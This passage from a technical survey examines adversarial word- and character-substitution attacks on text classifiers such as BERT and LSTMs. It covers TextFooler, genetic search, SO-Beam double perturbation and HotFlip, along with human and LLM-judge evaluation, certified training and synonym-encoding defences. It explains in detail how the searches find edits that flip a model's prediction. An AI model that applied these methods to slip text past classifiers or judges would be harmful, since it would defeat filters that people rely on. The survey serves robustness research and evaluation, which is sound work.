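Synonym swaps can also fail to preserve meaning, because a thesaurus lists synonyms for every sense of a word. It may list "bass" for "deep", since both can describe a low voice, but "a bass and meaningful film" is nonsense. If the encoder accepts such a swap and the classifier changes its prediction, the curve counts the result as a valid example in the encoder's favor. Morris did not have people check either set of texts.

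He reports that at any given point the synonym attack had found more than twice as many examples as the antonym attack, and infers that most examples that text attacks produce may be first-order. But the antonym attack was harder because it had to change three words, each of which needed an antonym, while the synonym attack could stop after one. The ratio might be quite different if the antonym attack could also stop after one.

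The curve also does not measure what share of a real attack's output is invalid. The antonym attack looks for meaning changes on purpose. An ordinary attack only looks for words that change the prediction, but changing the meaning is a very reliable way to do that. If the candidates to replace "meaningful" include "significant" and "pointless", "pointless" will lower the probability of "positive" more, and the attack will keep it unless the constraint rejects it. The search therefore favours candidates that the similarity model gets wrong. A model that errs on 5 percent of random swaps could err on far more than 5 percent of the swaps an attack keeps.

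### What people say about the altered texts

Estimating the invalid share requires showing the altered texts to people. Morris supports his inference with an earlier human study, which he summarises as finding that the genetic attack and TextFooler preserve meaning around 65 percent of the time. The main results of that study, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), are less favourable. People rated from 1 to 5 whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, with 3 meaning "not sure" and 4 meaning "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, while a text needed an average of at least 4 to count as valid.

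Alzantot and colleagues had reported that people in their own study classified the genetic attack's examples correctly and found them similar to the originals. Both findings can be true because, as Morris and colleagues point out, people may call two sentences similar when they differ by a few words, even if those words change the meaning. In one example, TextFooler replaced three words in a phrase of praise, turning "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

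They then tightened TextFooler's constraints until people agreed that the meaning survived. This took a minimum similarity of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between texts, plus a grammar checker. They call the result TFAdjusted and ran it against BERT:

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
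| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The drop of more than 70 points is the best-known evidence that attacks on text owe much of their success to lax constraints, but it doesn't measure the share of invalid examples, because a stricter threshold also rejects good texts. Morris's synonym attack reversed BERT's prediction on the pop-songs review by replacing "however" with "still" and "disgust" with "horror", which is a fair paraphrase. The encoder scored it at 0.96, so a threshold of 0.98 would reject it along with "Two women are standing down". A threshold of 0.95 would have accepted the review and rejected the other text.

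TFAdjusted still finds genuine errors. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" switched BERT's prediction from negative to positive. The edit barely changes the meaning, so the constraint was not at fault.

Restricting the list of synonyms limited TFAdjusted's success more than checking the finished sentence with the similarity model did, at least at TFAdjusted's thresholds. When Morris and colleagues removed the sentence encoder, success on MR rose from 10.6 to 28.7 percent. When they instead removed the limit on the distance between swapped words in the counter-fitted table, it rose to 52.9 percent.

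The same study also shows that TextFooler appeared to beat the genetic attack because its constraints were looser. When both searches used TextFooler's constraints against BERT on MR, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0 percent of texts and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1 percent. Under the strict constraints, the rates were 12.0 and 10.6 percent. TextFooler's actual advantage is that it needs fewer queries, 77 per text under its own constraints compared with about 3,200 for the genetic search.

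### A changed meaning with an unchanged label

For a classifier, the important question is whether the correct label has changed, not whether the meaning has. Xu and colleagues asked people about both. They took 50 altered texts from each of three attacks, including TextFooler and HotFlip, at each of two attack strengths. Workers judged whether each altered text was a good paraphrase and how natural it read. They also judged its sentiment without seeing the original. All three attacks traded some preservation of sentiment for success. Xu and colleagues say the attacks in a way "cheat" by reversing the sentence's sentiment, especially in short restaurant reviews.

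They also found that the Universal Sentence Encoder's scores generally matched people's judgments of meaning. This doesn't contradict Morris, because they compared attacks by their average scores, while a constraint has to be right about individual texts. The encoder can rank TextFooler above a worse attack and still be wrong about "standing down".

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) replaced the search algorithm with people. It asked 43 crowdworkers to change single words in IMDB reviews while preserving the meaning and grammar. An interface showed them how each change affected the prediction of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The workers fooled the model on 48.8 percent of 170 reviews, compared with 99.4 percent for TextFooler and 38.2 percent for the genetic attack.

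Other people then rated the sentiment of each successful example. The average rating matched the original label for only 58 percent of the examples made by people, who had been trying to preserve the meaning, compared with 93 percent for TextFooler, 86 percent for the genetic attack and 82 percent for each of two other attacks. These percentages exclude 80 texts whose average rating fell exactly in the middle of the scale.

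An attack can change the meaning of a sentence without changing the sentiment of the whole review, which explains how the 93 percent figure is compatible with TextFooler's average meaning rating of 3.41 on the same dataset. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen" to "one of the neatest movies i ve ever seen", which reverses the sentence. The rest of the review is still hostile, and raters who read all of it gave it the most negative rating possible, but the classifier wrongly labeled it positive.

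A similarity model that accepts this change has made a mistake about meaning, so the review is a second-order example. It is also an adversarial example in the ordinary sense, because the right label is still "negative". Morris argues that once the meaning has changed, there is no reason to expect the classifier's answer to stay the same. That holds for "standing down" but fails here. For a text that has passed the constraint and changed the prediction from a correct one, there are four cases:

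| | Right label unchanged | Right label changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning kept** | The classifier errs ("film" to "films") | Possibly neither errs ("why" to "wherefore") |
| **Meaning changed** | Both err ("dullest" to "neatest") | The similarity model errs, and the classifier may be right ("sitting" to "standing") |

The "wherefore" example comes from Morris and colleagues, who imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing a word with a perfect synonym can change a passage's correct label.

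Cases where both models err are probably common in long reviews, where one sentence rarely decides the label, and rare in entailment, where a single word often does. Benchmark designers should therefore ask people to label the altered text if they want to count the classifier's mistakes, but they need to ask whether its meaning has changed if they want to know whether an attacker could get a particular message past a filter.

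An attacker may also need the text not to look tampered with. In the study by Morris and colleagues, people could tell TextFooler's sentences from real ones 69.2 percent of the time and TFAdjusted's 58.8 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) had people rate sentences from four attacks on a scale of suspiciousness instead of answering yes or no, then trained a model to predict the ratings. They show that an attack can use this model's score as a constraint to produce less suspicious text. However, the search can also exploit any such scoring model.

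### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers still use automatic ones. Formento and colleagues cite a high similarity score as evidence that the meaning stays the same. They add that their counter-fitted table contains only vetted synonyms, although counter-fitting leaves some errors in such tables.

A 2024 competition on misinformation classifiers scored how well adversarial examples preserved meaning using BLEURT, a model trained to rate how well one text matches another. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), one team's account, reports that human judges found the meaning preserved in only 11% of the adversarial examples, far fewer than the automatic scores suggested. About a quarter of the changes were negations, such as "Grease did not have a soundtrack" becoming "Grease did include a soundtrack". Part of the gap arose because the competition averaged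 BLEURT over the sentences of a long text, while the human judges considered the text as a whole. If one sentence in ten reverses its meaning and the other nine are identical, the average stays high.

A large language model ought to notice a change in meaning such as an added soundtrack, and several recent papers use one as the judge. *LBA* (2026), a label-only attack for small query budgets, uses GPT-4o and human evaluators to assess whether its examples work by altering the meaning. GPT-4o classified 91.5 percent of the unaltered film reviews correctly, so some of its disagreements with the original labels would arise even if the attack had changed nothing. An altered review might also fool GPT-4o in the same way as it fooled the target. The judge's label alone does not show whether the meaning changed or GPT-4o made one of these errors.

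*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) tests detectors of machine-written text against 36 kinds of rewriting and checks the rewrites with BERTScore, GPT-4o and human annotators. BERTScore ranged from 0.751 to 0.982 across the kinds of rewriting, and GPT-4o's ratings ranged from 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5. Three annotators read 300 pairs, from which the paper concludes that at least 92 percent of the rewrites were fluent and "topically faithful". Topical faithfulness is a weaker standard than preserving the meaning. The negation in the Grease example would pass, because both sentences are about whether the film had a soundtrack.

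Judges can also be too strict. *perturber* (2026) presents a service that rewrites text for testing other systems, and uses Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether 313 pairs of texts have the same meaning. The model gave low scores to rewrites with altered characters, although, according to the paper, a reader would still understand them the same way. The paper also measures edit distance to check that the judge isn't just approving text that has barely changed. This is sensible, but it doesn't help with a rewrite that changes many words and replaces an important one with its opposite.

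Language models are good at checking ordinary text. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier Predictions* (2025) used them to verify labels drawn from about 250 kinds of customer request, and the best versions matched or beat regular human annotators when experts' labels were the standard. But the text an attack produces is not ordinary. If the attack's search uses the checker as its constraint, it will keep whatever the checker wrongly approves. Examples are not selected to fool a checker that only reviews them once they are finished, so an audit should use a different checker from the one in the attack, though the two may still share some errors.

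Research on language models as judges gives reason for caution about using them to check meaning. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) attacked a range of these judges and found that their robustness varies substantially with the task and model. Morris's antonym attack could test judges of meaning, because it needs only a similarity score, which a language model can supply. People would have to read the texts it finds and discard those in which the antonym swaps cancel out and leave the meaning unchanged.

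## Altering the sentence before the synonym swap

The genetic attack and TextFooler start from a test sentence and are designed to keep its meaning at every step. If neither can change the prediction for "a deep and meaningful film", the model is counted as robust on that sentence. But a test set is a small sample of the reviews people could write, and Zhang and colleagues ask whether the result would hold for a slightly different sample.

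Their method, double perturbation, searches near each test sentence for a vulnerable example, a sentence whose prediction flips after one synonym swap. Only that swap has to preserve meaning. They call ordinary attacks, which alter the test sentence directly, "first-order", but again the term doesn't refer to derivatives.

### The neighbourhood and the patch words

The first alteration produces a neighbourhood of sentences that differ from the test sentence in at most k words and still read naturally. The method blanks out one word at a time and uses DistilBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, to find replacements. It keeps at most 20 candidates per blank and drops any whose score is 3 or more below the best one. The scores are logarithmic, so a word must be at least about one-twentieth as probable as the top candidate (e³ ≈ 20). Repeating the step on the resulting sentences gives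 sentences with two changes, then three, and so on up to k.

For "a deep and ___ film", the proposals might include "moving", "disturbing" and "meaningless". All three are acceptable, even though "meaningless" reverses the review's sentiment.

The second alteration swaps one word for a synonym. Zhang and colleagues call the two synonyms patch words and write them as a pair p, here (film, movie). If x is a sentence containing "film", then x ⊕ p is the same sentence with "movie". The prediction difference is

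F(x; p) = f(x ⊕ p) − f(x)

where f is 1 for a positive prediction and 0 for a negative one. F is therefore 0 when the swap leaves the prediction alone and 1 or −1 when it flips it. A neighbour with a non-zero F is a vulnerable example.

This test doesn't require knowing the neighbour's correct label. If "film" and "movie" mean the same thing, both versions of the sentence should have the same label, so a classifier that gives them different labels must be wrong about at least one of them.

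The attack picks one pair of patch words for each test sentence before it starts searching. For every word in the sentence that has a counter-fitted synonym, it gives the target model the word and the synonym separately, each as a one-word review. It then chooses the pair with the largest difference in the probability of "positive".

### SO-Enum and SO-Beam

SO-Enum tries every sentence in the neighbourhood, which is practical only for small k, so Zhang and colleagues use k = 2. If a sentence has 20 words and each blank has 20 proposals, there are 400 neighbours with one change and up to 160,000 after a second round. Six rounds would give around 4 quadrillion.

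SO-Beam reaches k = 6 by keeping only the most promising sentences. In each round it makes every one-word change to each sentence it holds. If the synonym swap flips the prediction for any of the results, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the 20 sentences with the lowest value of

L = −log(1 − f_min) − log(f_max)

where f_min and f_max are the lower and higher of the two probabilities of "positive", before and after the swap. L falls as one probability approaches 0 and the other approaches 1, so the search moves toward sentences where the choice of synonym matters a great deal. Against an LSTM without special training, SO-Beam took 1.9 seconds per test sentence and SO-Enum took 7.0.

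In one case, the test review complains that a film "resembles a bad high school production of grease", and the patch words are "bad" and "unhealthy". Changing "grease" to "musicals" is enough. The classifier now gives the review a positive probability of 0.40 with "bad" and 0.67 with "unhealthy", so

L = −log(0.60) − log(0.67) ≈ 0.51 + 0.40 = 0.91

Two probabilities of 0.5 would give an L of 1.39. But a low L doesn't guarantee a flip. Probabilities of 0.05 and 0.45 give an L of 0.85, but both predictions are negative, so the attack checks for a flip separately.

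The first-order attacks also succeeded on this review. The genetic attack produced "a naughty high school production of lubrication". BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT, changed "bad" to "great", and the classifier then labeled the review positive. That label may well be correct for the changed text, which would make BAE's text a second-order example in the constraint sense. SO-Beam's swap is only a little better, since few people would call a bad school musical "unhealthy".

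### Certified training and what it guarantees

The most interesting targets are models trained specifically to resist synonym swaps. Adding an attack's examples to the training data helps little, because a long review has too many variants to cover. The median IMDB review has 10³¹ allowed variants in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019). Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation to train on a bound that covers all of a review's variants at once. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, a parallel 2019 paper, applies the technique to character changes as well as synonyms.

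For each word, the technique draws the smallest box containing the embeddings of the word and its allowed synonyms. In the two-number example from earlier, "film" is at (0.20, 0.70) and "movie" is at (0.30, 0.60), so the box runs from 0.20 to 0.30 in the first number and from 0.60 to 0.70 in the second. Suppose the classifier's score is 2a + b − 0.9, where a and b are the two numbers, and a score above zero means "positive". The lowest score in the box is 2 × 0.20 + 0.60 − 0.9 = 0.1. This is above zero, so the classifier predicts "positive" for every point in the box, including both words.

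The box also contains points that match no word, and these can make the bound too loose. If the constant were −1.05 instead of −0.9, "film" would score 0.05 and "movie" 0.15, both positive. But the lowest score in the box would be −0.05, so the method could not certify the prediction.

In a full network, the method passes intervals from layer to layer and ends with an upper bound on the loss. If the prediction is correct even in that worst case, the review has a certificate. Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and this upper bound, which pushes the model toward parameters that make certificates possible.

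The CNN, a network that processes short runs of neighbouring words, was tested on 1,000 IMDB reviews. When trained this way, it had certificates for 74.2 percent of them and classified 75.0 percent correctly under the genetic attack, so the certified bound was close to the lowest accuracy any attack could produce. With ordinary training, the same network had certificates for 0.1 percent and classified 7.9 percent correctly under attack. The certified training reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89 to 81 percent.

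A certificate covers one sentence and its allowed synonym swaps. If "a deep and meaningful film" has a certificate, "a profound and significant movie" must get the same prediction, provided those swaps are allowed. "A deep and moving film" is a different sentence and needs its own certificate. Computing one takes little time (Jia and colleagues needed 5 seconds for 1,000 reviews), but the attempt may fail. The 74.2 percent figure is a reasonable forecast for other reviews from the same source, but not for reviews that an attacker has picked because their certificates fail.

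### Results on short film reviews

Zhang and colleagues attacked nine sentiment classifiers on 872 sentences from SST-2, although they ran the slow genetic attack on only 100. Three of the four robust models used Jia and colleagues' training. The robust Transformer used a related method that covers up to six substitutions. (BERT has no robust version because they knew of no effective method for it.)

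| Target model | Genetic attack | BAE | SO-Enum | SO-Beam | Words SO-Beam changed before the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 57.0% | 69.7% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 1.2 |
| CNN | 62.0% | 71.0% | 95.3% | 99.8% | 1.2 |
| LSTM | 60.0% | 68.3% | 95.8% | 99.5% | 1.2 |
| Transformer | 73.0% | 74.3% | 95.4% | 98.0% | 1.1 |
| BERT | 41.0% | 61.5% | 94.3% | 98.7% | 1.4 |
| Robust bag of words | 28.0% | 63.1% | 81.5% | 88.4% | 1.4 |
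| Robust CNN | 23.0% | 64.4% | 91.0% | 96.0% | 1.3 |
| Robust LSTM | 24.0% | 61.0% | 62.9% | 77.5% | 1.8 |
| Robust Transformer | 56.0% | 71.6% | 91.2% | 96.2% | 1.3 |

Certified training cut the genetic attack's success rate against the CNN from 62 to 23 percent but barely affected SO-Beam's. The training helped the LSTM most, and SO-Beam also had to change the most words when attacking that model.

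The table doesn't show that SO-Beam is a stronger attack than the genetic one, because their success rates measure different things. The genetic attack succeeds if it finds a synonymous version of the test sentence that the model gets wrong, while SO-Beam succeeds if a synonym swap changes the model's prediction for at least one of the thousands of sentences around the test sentence. SO-Beam's task is easier in that it is allowed to change the test sentence's meaning before the swap, but harder in that it gets only one swap with one pair of patch words. A success rate of 96 percent also doesn't mean that 96 percent of nearby sentences are vulnerable. When the same language model replaced up to six words at random, with no search, this produced vulnerable examples for only 15 to 25 percent of the test sentences on the robust models.

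Zhang and colleagues explain their high rates by the fact that robust training and first-order attacks both focus on the test set, while their own attacks go beyond it. This is doubtful for robust training, which uses only training sentences, so the test sentences are as new to the model as their neighbours are. The main difference is probably that SO-Beam can search thousands of neighbours for one that fails.

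They also describe the robust models as provably robust to these synonyms on the test set. That can hardly be true of the whole set, since the genetic attack, which also uses counter-fitted synonyms, succeeded on 23 to 56 percent of the sentences it tried. The most direct evidence for their claim would be vulnerable examples next to certified sentences, but they don't report how many SST-2 sentences had certificates, so it is unclear how often SO-Beam found such examples.

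Image classifiers have a similar problem. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019), which shares two authors with the double perturbation paper, rescaled and shifted the pixel values of test images. Adversarially trained models were again easy to fool near these new images. The paper attributes this to the images' distance from the training data. SO-Beam's sentences are typically only one or two words from a test sentence, so distance is a less convincing explanation for why models are easy to fool near them.

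### Some vulnerable examples must exist

A sceptic might say that SO-Beam was bound to find something. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out that any classifier that gives more than one answer has inputs arbitrarily close to its decision boundary, where a tiny change flips the prediction. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) states this as a formal result for inputs made of real numbers, such as images.

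The argument doesn't carry over directly to text, because some word changes, such as "meaningful" to "meaningless", should flip the prediction. A classifier could in principle change its prediction only for edits like this and never for a synonym swap.

Jia and colleagues considered giving the same embedding to all words connected by a chain of allowed synonym swaps. Out of 50,000 words, 19,122 fell into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A series of supposed synonyms therefore connects "a good film" to "a bad film". A classifier that is right about both ends has to change its answer somewhere along the chain, which creates a vulnerable example at that point. At least one link in the chain must join words that differ in meaning, so the change isn't necessarily an error.

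So we learn little about a model from the existence of vulnerable examples, and more from how close they are to ordinary sentences. One or two words can change a short review completely, so a distance of 1.3 words can be less close than it sounds. For the robust CNN, SO-Beam turned "a tender, heartfelt family drama" into "a somber, heartfelt funeral drama" and then swapped "heartfelt" for "deepest". Other cases are stronger evidence against the model. In a review that calls Mr. Tsai "a very original painter", changing "is" to "was" in a later clause was enough to make the model's prediction switch from negative to positive when "artist" replaced "painter".

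Most of these flips are between two low-confidence predictions. In the Tsai case, the model predicted "negative" with 52 percent confidence before the swap and "positive" with 55 percent after it. Across all 14 examples that Zhang and colleagues print for the robust CNN, confidence never exceeds 66 percent before or after the swap. An LSTM without robust training could flip between predictions with much higher confidence. It classified "the movie is just a pretty old monster" as negative with 94 percent confidence, then as positive with the same confidence when "longtime" replaced "old".

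Jia and colleagues saw the same pattern on IMDB. When the genetic attack succeeded, their robust CNN had been more than 70 percent confident in its original answer only 14 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the ordinary CNN. Robust training seems to stop the attack from changing many of the model's confident answers, but not its less confident ones.

This suggests a fairer standard than requiring no vulnerable examples. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires a classifier to be robust only where its confidence exceeds some level, then looks for the lowest level at which this holds for every input. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* instead lets the model abstain near the boundary. SO-Beam could roughly test either property if it kept searching for the most confident contradiction. It currently stops at the first flip, so the printed examples may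 make the robust CNN look better than it is.

### Whether the swap preserves the sentiment

Zhang and colleagues had people rate sentences from 100 successful SO-Beam attacks from 1 to 5 for how likely they were to be unaltered originals. The test sentences averaged 3.87 and the vulnerable examples 3.63. The difference was somewhat larger on an automatic measure, perplexity under GPT-2, which is higher for less probable text. Median perplexity rose from 168 to 210 for the robust CNN. They used the median because perplexity can be very high for short sentences, such as 6,740 for "that proves perfect cheat."

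The annotators also rated the sentiment of each sentence before and after the synonym swap. The sentiment stayed the same for 85 percent of the original sentences but only 71 percent of the vulnerable examples. For the other 29 percent, the classifier may have been right to change its prediction. If the 71 percent figure also held for the robust CNN, SO-Beam's 96.0 percent would fall to about 68 percent, and many test sentences would still have a genuine failure nearby.

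The 71 percent could understate the share of valid swaps. A pair counted as the same only if both versions were positive or both were negative, so a sentence that people found neutral before and after the swap counted as changed. The figure could also overstate the share, because a swap can preserve the sentiment and still alter the meaning. For example, one patch replaces horror "fans" with horror "stalkers", but the sentence remains a complaint about the film.

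The choice of patch words probably makes the problem worse. The attack picks the pair that the classifier treats most differently, and a classifier should treat two words differently if they aren't really synonyms. The printed examples include "quarry" for "career" and "backwards" for "back". This weakness affects the original sentences too, which may be why 15 percent of them failed. The further drop to 71 percent must come from the altered context or from chance, since the patch words are the same.

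### Defences that apply to every sentence

One way to protect all sentences is to hide the swap from the classifier. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, group synonyms into clusters and replace each word with its cluster's code before the classifier sees it. If "film" and "movie" share a code, the classifier receives the same input for both, so F(x; p) is 0 for this pair in every sentence, including those not in any dataset.

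Deciding where a cluster ends is difficult, since merging every allowed pair would put "good" and "bad" together. Their algorithm goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least. A word without a code takes the code of its nearest synonym that has one, or becomes a new code if none does. Any of its synonyms that still have no code then get the same one. This can break up the long chains of synonyms, but it also puts some synonym pairs in different clusters, and SO-Beam could still use those pairs. *Robust Encodings* (2020), which uses clusters to defend against typos, describes the choice of clusters as a trade-off between stability and fidelity, because bigger clusters block more attacks but discard more differences in meaning.

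The encoding worked well for BERT on IMDB. It raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 40.7 to 89.3 percent and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.3 to 89.5. The CNN reached only 71.8 percent under the same attack, compared with 86.8 on unaltered reviews, so many harmful swaps must still have crossed between clusters. Wang and colleagues tested the encoding only against attacks that start from a sentence in the dataset, so we don't know how well it would work against SO-Beam.

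Another approach limits how far any swap can move the model's output. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) bounds the first derivatives of the output and trains the model to keep those bounds small. *S-GBT* adds bounds on the second derivatives. If a swap changes the jth input number by δⱼ, the output changes by at most

Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

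where M and T are the bounds on the first and second derivatives. M and T hold across the whole range of inputs, not just near the training or test sentences. A sentence can therefore be vulnerable only if its score is already within this distance of the boundary, and that is the kind of guarantee that SO-Beam calls for.

However, the second term doesn't tighten the guarantee. If the first derivatives never exceed M along the path from the original input to the altered one, the first term alone bounds the change. Any advantage of *S-GBT* must therefore come from how the extra penalty affects training.

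The reported advantage is also hard to interpret. The paper claims an improvement in "certified robust accuracy" of up to 23.4 percent, but its results show accuracy under three attacks, not certificates. The 23.4 percent comes from a CNN classifying questions from Yahoo! Answers. With *S-GBT*, its accuracy is 90.7 percent under attack and 63.3 percent on unaltered text. Accuracy is higher under attack because that figure counts only texts that the model classified correctly beforehand. As a share of all texts, it would be about 57 percent. The best earlier defence scores 67.3 percent under attack and 72.8 percent on unaltered text. Every earlier defence scores lower under attack than on unaltered text, as one would expect if those figures counted all texts. If they did, *S-GBT* would be worse than the best earlier defence in this case.

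Other recent work extends certificates to larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds grow with network depth and become useless for BERT. *CluCERT* (2025) instead certifies large language models by sampling 1,000 altered versions of each input. But it still calculates a separate certificate for each input, so SO-Beam could look for neighbours without a certificate.

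### Measuring bias in the neighbourhood

Zhang and colleagues use the same neighbourhoods to measure whether a classifier treats groups of people differently. The patch words are now a pair such as (actor, actress), and instead of looking for one bad case, they average over the neighbourhood:

B = average of [probability of "positive" after the swap − probability before it]

A positive B means that the classifier tends to favour "actress". To see whether altering sentences could reveal a bias that doesn't show up on the test set, the researchers kept only test sentences on which the swap changed the probability by less than 0.005, which left just two sentences with "actor". Changing up to three words in each produced 141,780 neighbours. B was slightly negative on the two originals but clearly positive on the neighbours.

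Averaging avoids the main objection to SO-Beam, since no search selects the worst case. But 141,780 variants of two sentences are much weaker evidence than 141,780 independent reviews. One of the originals is about a lead actor "who is out of their depth", and most of its variants repeat much of its wording. The full set of test sentences supports the result better, because it shows a bias in the same direction for most pairs of gendered words. Training the classifier on extra copies of the data with the genders swapped also reduced the bias.

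A word with several meanings can make the measure misleading. The classifier became more negative when "straight" replaced "gay", which may have happened because reviewers in the training data often dismiss a film as "straight to video". The change could be mistaken for a bias about sexual orientation.

The measure also assumes that swapping the word should not change the answer. That is usually true for film reviews, but a chatbot's medical advice may need to depend on whether the patient is a man or a woman. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore labels around 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the demographic detail should affect the response.

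## HotFlip and the role of curvature

SO-Beam, TextFooler and the genetic attack measure the effect of a swap by running the target model on the altered sentence. Checking every swap this way is slow, because a 20-word review with a vocabulary of 30,000 has about 600,000 possible one-word changes, and each needs its own run. A white-box attacker can use the gradient to estimate the effects of all of them from one forward and one backward pass. The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between one word and another, so it can be badly wrong if the loss curves.

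### Matching the signs of the gradient

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) appear to have been the first to adapt gradient-based image attacks to recurrent networks, in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network reads one word at a time, feeding the same layer each word together with the layer's output from the previous word. Backpropagation doesn't work directly on this loop, so they unrolled it into one copy of the layer per word and then differentiated as usual.

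The attack targets an LSTM film-review classifier with a dictionary of 10,000 words and embeddings of 128 numbers. For a given word, it computes how the score of the current label changes with each number in the embedding and keeps only the signs. It then searches the dictionary for the word whose embedding differs from the current one in the directions that lower the score. It replaces words this way until the prediction changes.

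In the two-number example from earlier, "film" is at (0.20, 0.70) and "movie" is at (0.30, 0.60). If the label's score falls when the first number rises and when the second number falls, replacing "film" with "movie" moves both numbers in the direction the attack needs. The attack chooses only among real words, so it never has to round a point that corresponds to no word to the nearest one that does.

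The attack fooled the LSTM on all 2,000 reviews it tried, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71. But the LSTM had been trained on these reviews and had largely memorised them, classifying 100 percent of them correctly, compared with 78 percent of new ones. The experiment doesn't measure how many changes a new review would need. The altered text is also poor. "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", and Papernot and colleagues leave grammar to future work.

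Keeping only the signs also loses useful information, because a difference of 0.001 in one of the 128 numbers counts as much as a difference of 1. If "turnip" is at (0.90, −0.50), it matches the signs as well as "movie" does, although it is much further from "film".

### A flip as a vector

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the sizes as well as the signs. They designed their attack mainly for classifiers that process text character by character, so a token is a single character and its one-hot vector has one position for each character in the alphabet. Changing the character a to b replaces a 1 with a 0 at a's position and a 0 with a 1 at b's. The change, or flip, is therefore a vector v with −1 in one place, 1 in another and zeros everywhere else. The slope of the loss J in this direction is

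∇J·v = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

where x⁽ᵃ⁾ and x⁽ᵇ⁾ are the entries for a and b at that place in the text. HotFlip uses this slope as its estimate of how much the flip would raise the loss. One backward pass supplies the derivatives for every character at every place, and finding the best flip is then a matter of subtraction.

The derivative of the loss with respect to a character b that isn't in the text is the rate at which the loss would change if the input contained a small amount of b alongside the existing character a. No real text contains such a mixture, but the network can process it because it multiplies the one-hot vector by the embedding table, and a mixed vector gives a weighted sum of the table's rows.

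The same arithmetic works for words, and one can do it directly on the embeddings. The estimated gain is the gradient with respect to the current word's embedding, multiplied entry by entry with the difference between the two embeddings and summed. Suppose the gradient at "film" is (3, −2). The estimates are then

- for "movie", 3 × 0.10 + (−2) × (−0.10) = 0.5
- for "turnip", 3 × 0.70 + (−2) × (−1.20) = 4.5

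HotFlip would choose "turnip". For words in the same direction from the original, the estimate grows in proportion to distance, so without a constraint the attack tends to choose distant words, which are rarely synonyms. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives examples from a similar attack on translation from French. Without a constraint, it turned "Pourquoi faire cela?" ("Why do this?") into "construisant faire cela?" (roughly "building do this?"). Limiting it to the nearest neighbours of "pourquoi" produced "interrogez" ("interrogate"), which is little better. An attack that could only swap letters produced "Puorquoi", which any French reader would understand.

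HotFlip and the fast gradient sign method both maximise the gradient multiplied by the change, which estimates how much the loss will increase. The fast gradient sign method can change every pixel of an image by up to ε, whereas HotFlip checks a finite list of replacements and picks the one with the highest estimate. *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes most white-box attacks on text as following the fast gradient sign method. However, someone attacking an image can reduce ε until the estimate is accurate and then take more steps, which is not possible with HotFlip because a replacement such as "film" with "movie" can't be made smaller.

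HotFlip can also insert and delete characters. Inserting "!" into "past" to make "pas!t" changes the fourth character from "t" to "!" and the fifth from blank to "t", so HotFlip treats it as two flips and adds their slopes. It then divides the sum by √(2N), the length of the combined vector for N flips. Without this division, an edit near the start of a long word would tend to score higher just because it involves more flips.

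To make several changes, the attack uses beam search and computes a new gradient for each of the b texts it keeps at each step. Making r changes takes on the order of br forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every possible flip at every step would take on the order of brL|V| forward passes, where L is the length of the text in characters and |V| is the size of the alphabet. With b = 10, r = 20, L = 200 and |V| = 70, the attack needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while testing every flip would need about 2.8 million forward passes.

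### Misspelled news stories

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, a dataset of news stories sorted into four topics. The classifier builds a vector for each word from its characters and passes these vectors to an LSTM. The attack could change at most 10 percent of the characters and could not turn one vocabulary word into another, such as "mood" into "moon".

HotFlip can sometimes change a classifier's label by editing a single character. The classifier labelled a story that Soweto marked its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism" as World with 57 percent confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made it Sci/Tech with 95 percent confidence. With a beam width of 10, HotFlip made the classifier mislabel more than 90 percent of the stories with at least 90 percent confidence. Greedy search was less successful, especially at high confidence. At a 50 percent confidence threshold, HotFlip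 with beam search changed 4.18 percent of the characters on average. About 80 percent of the edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one.

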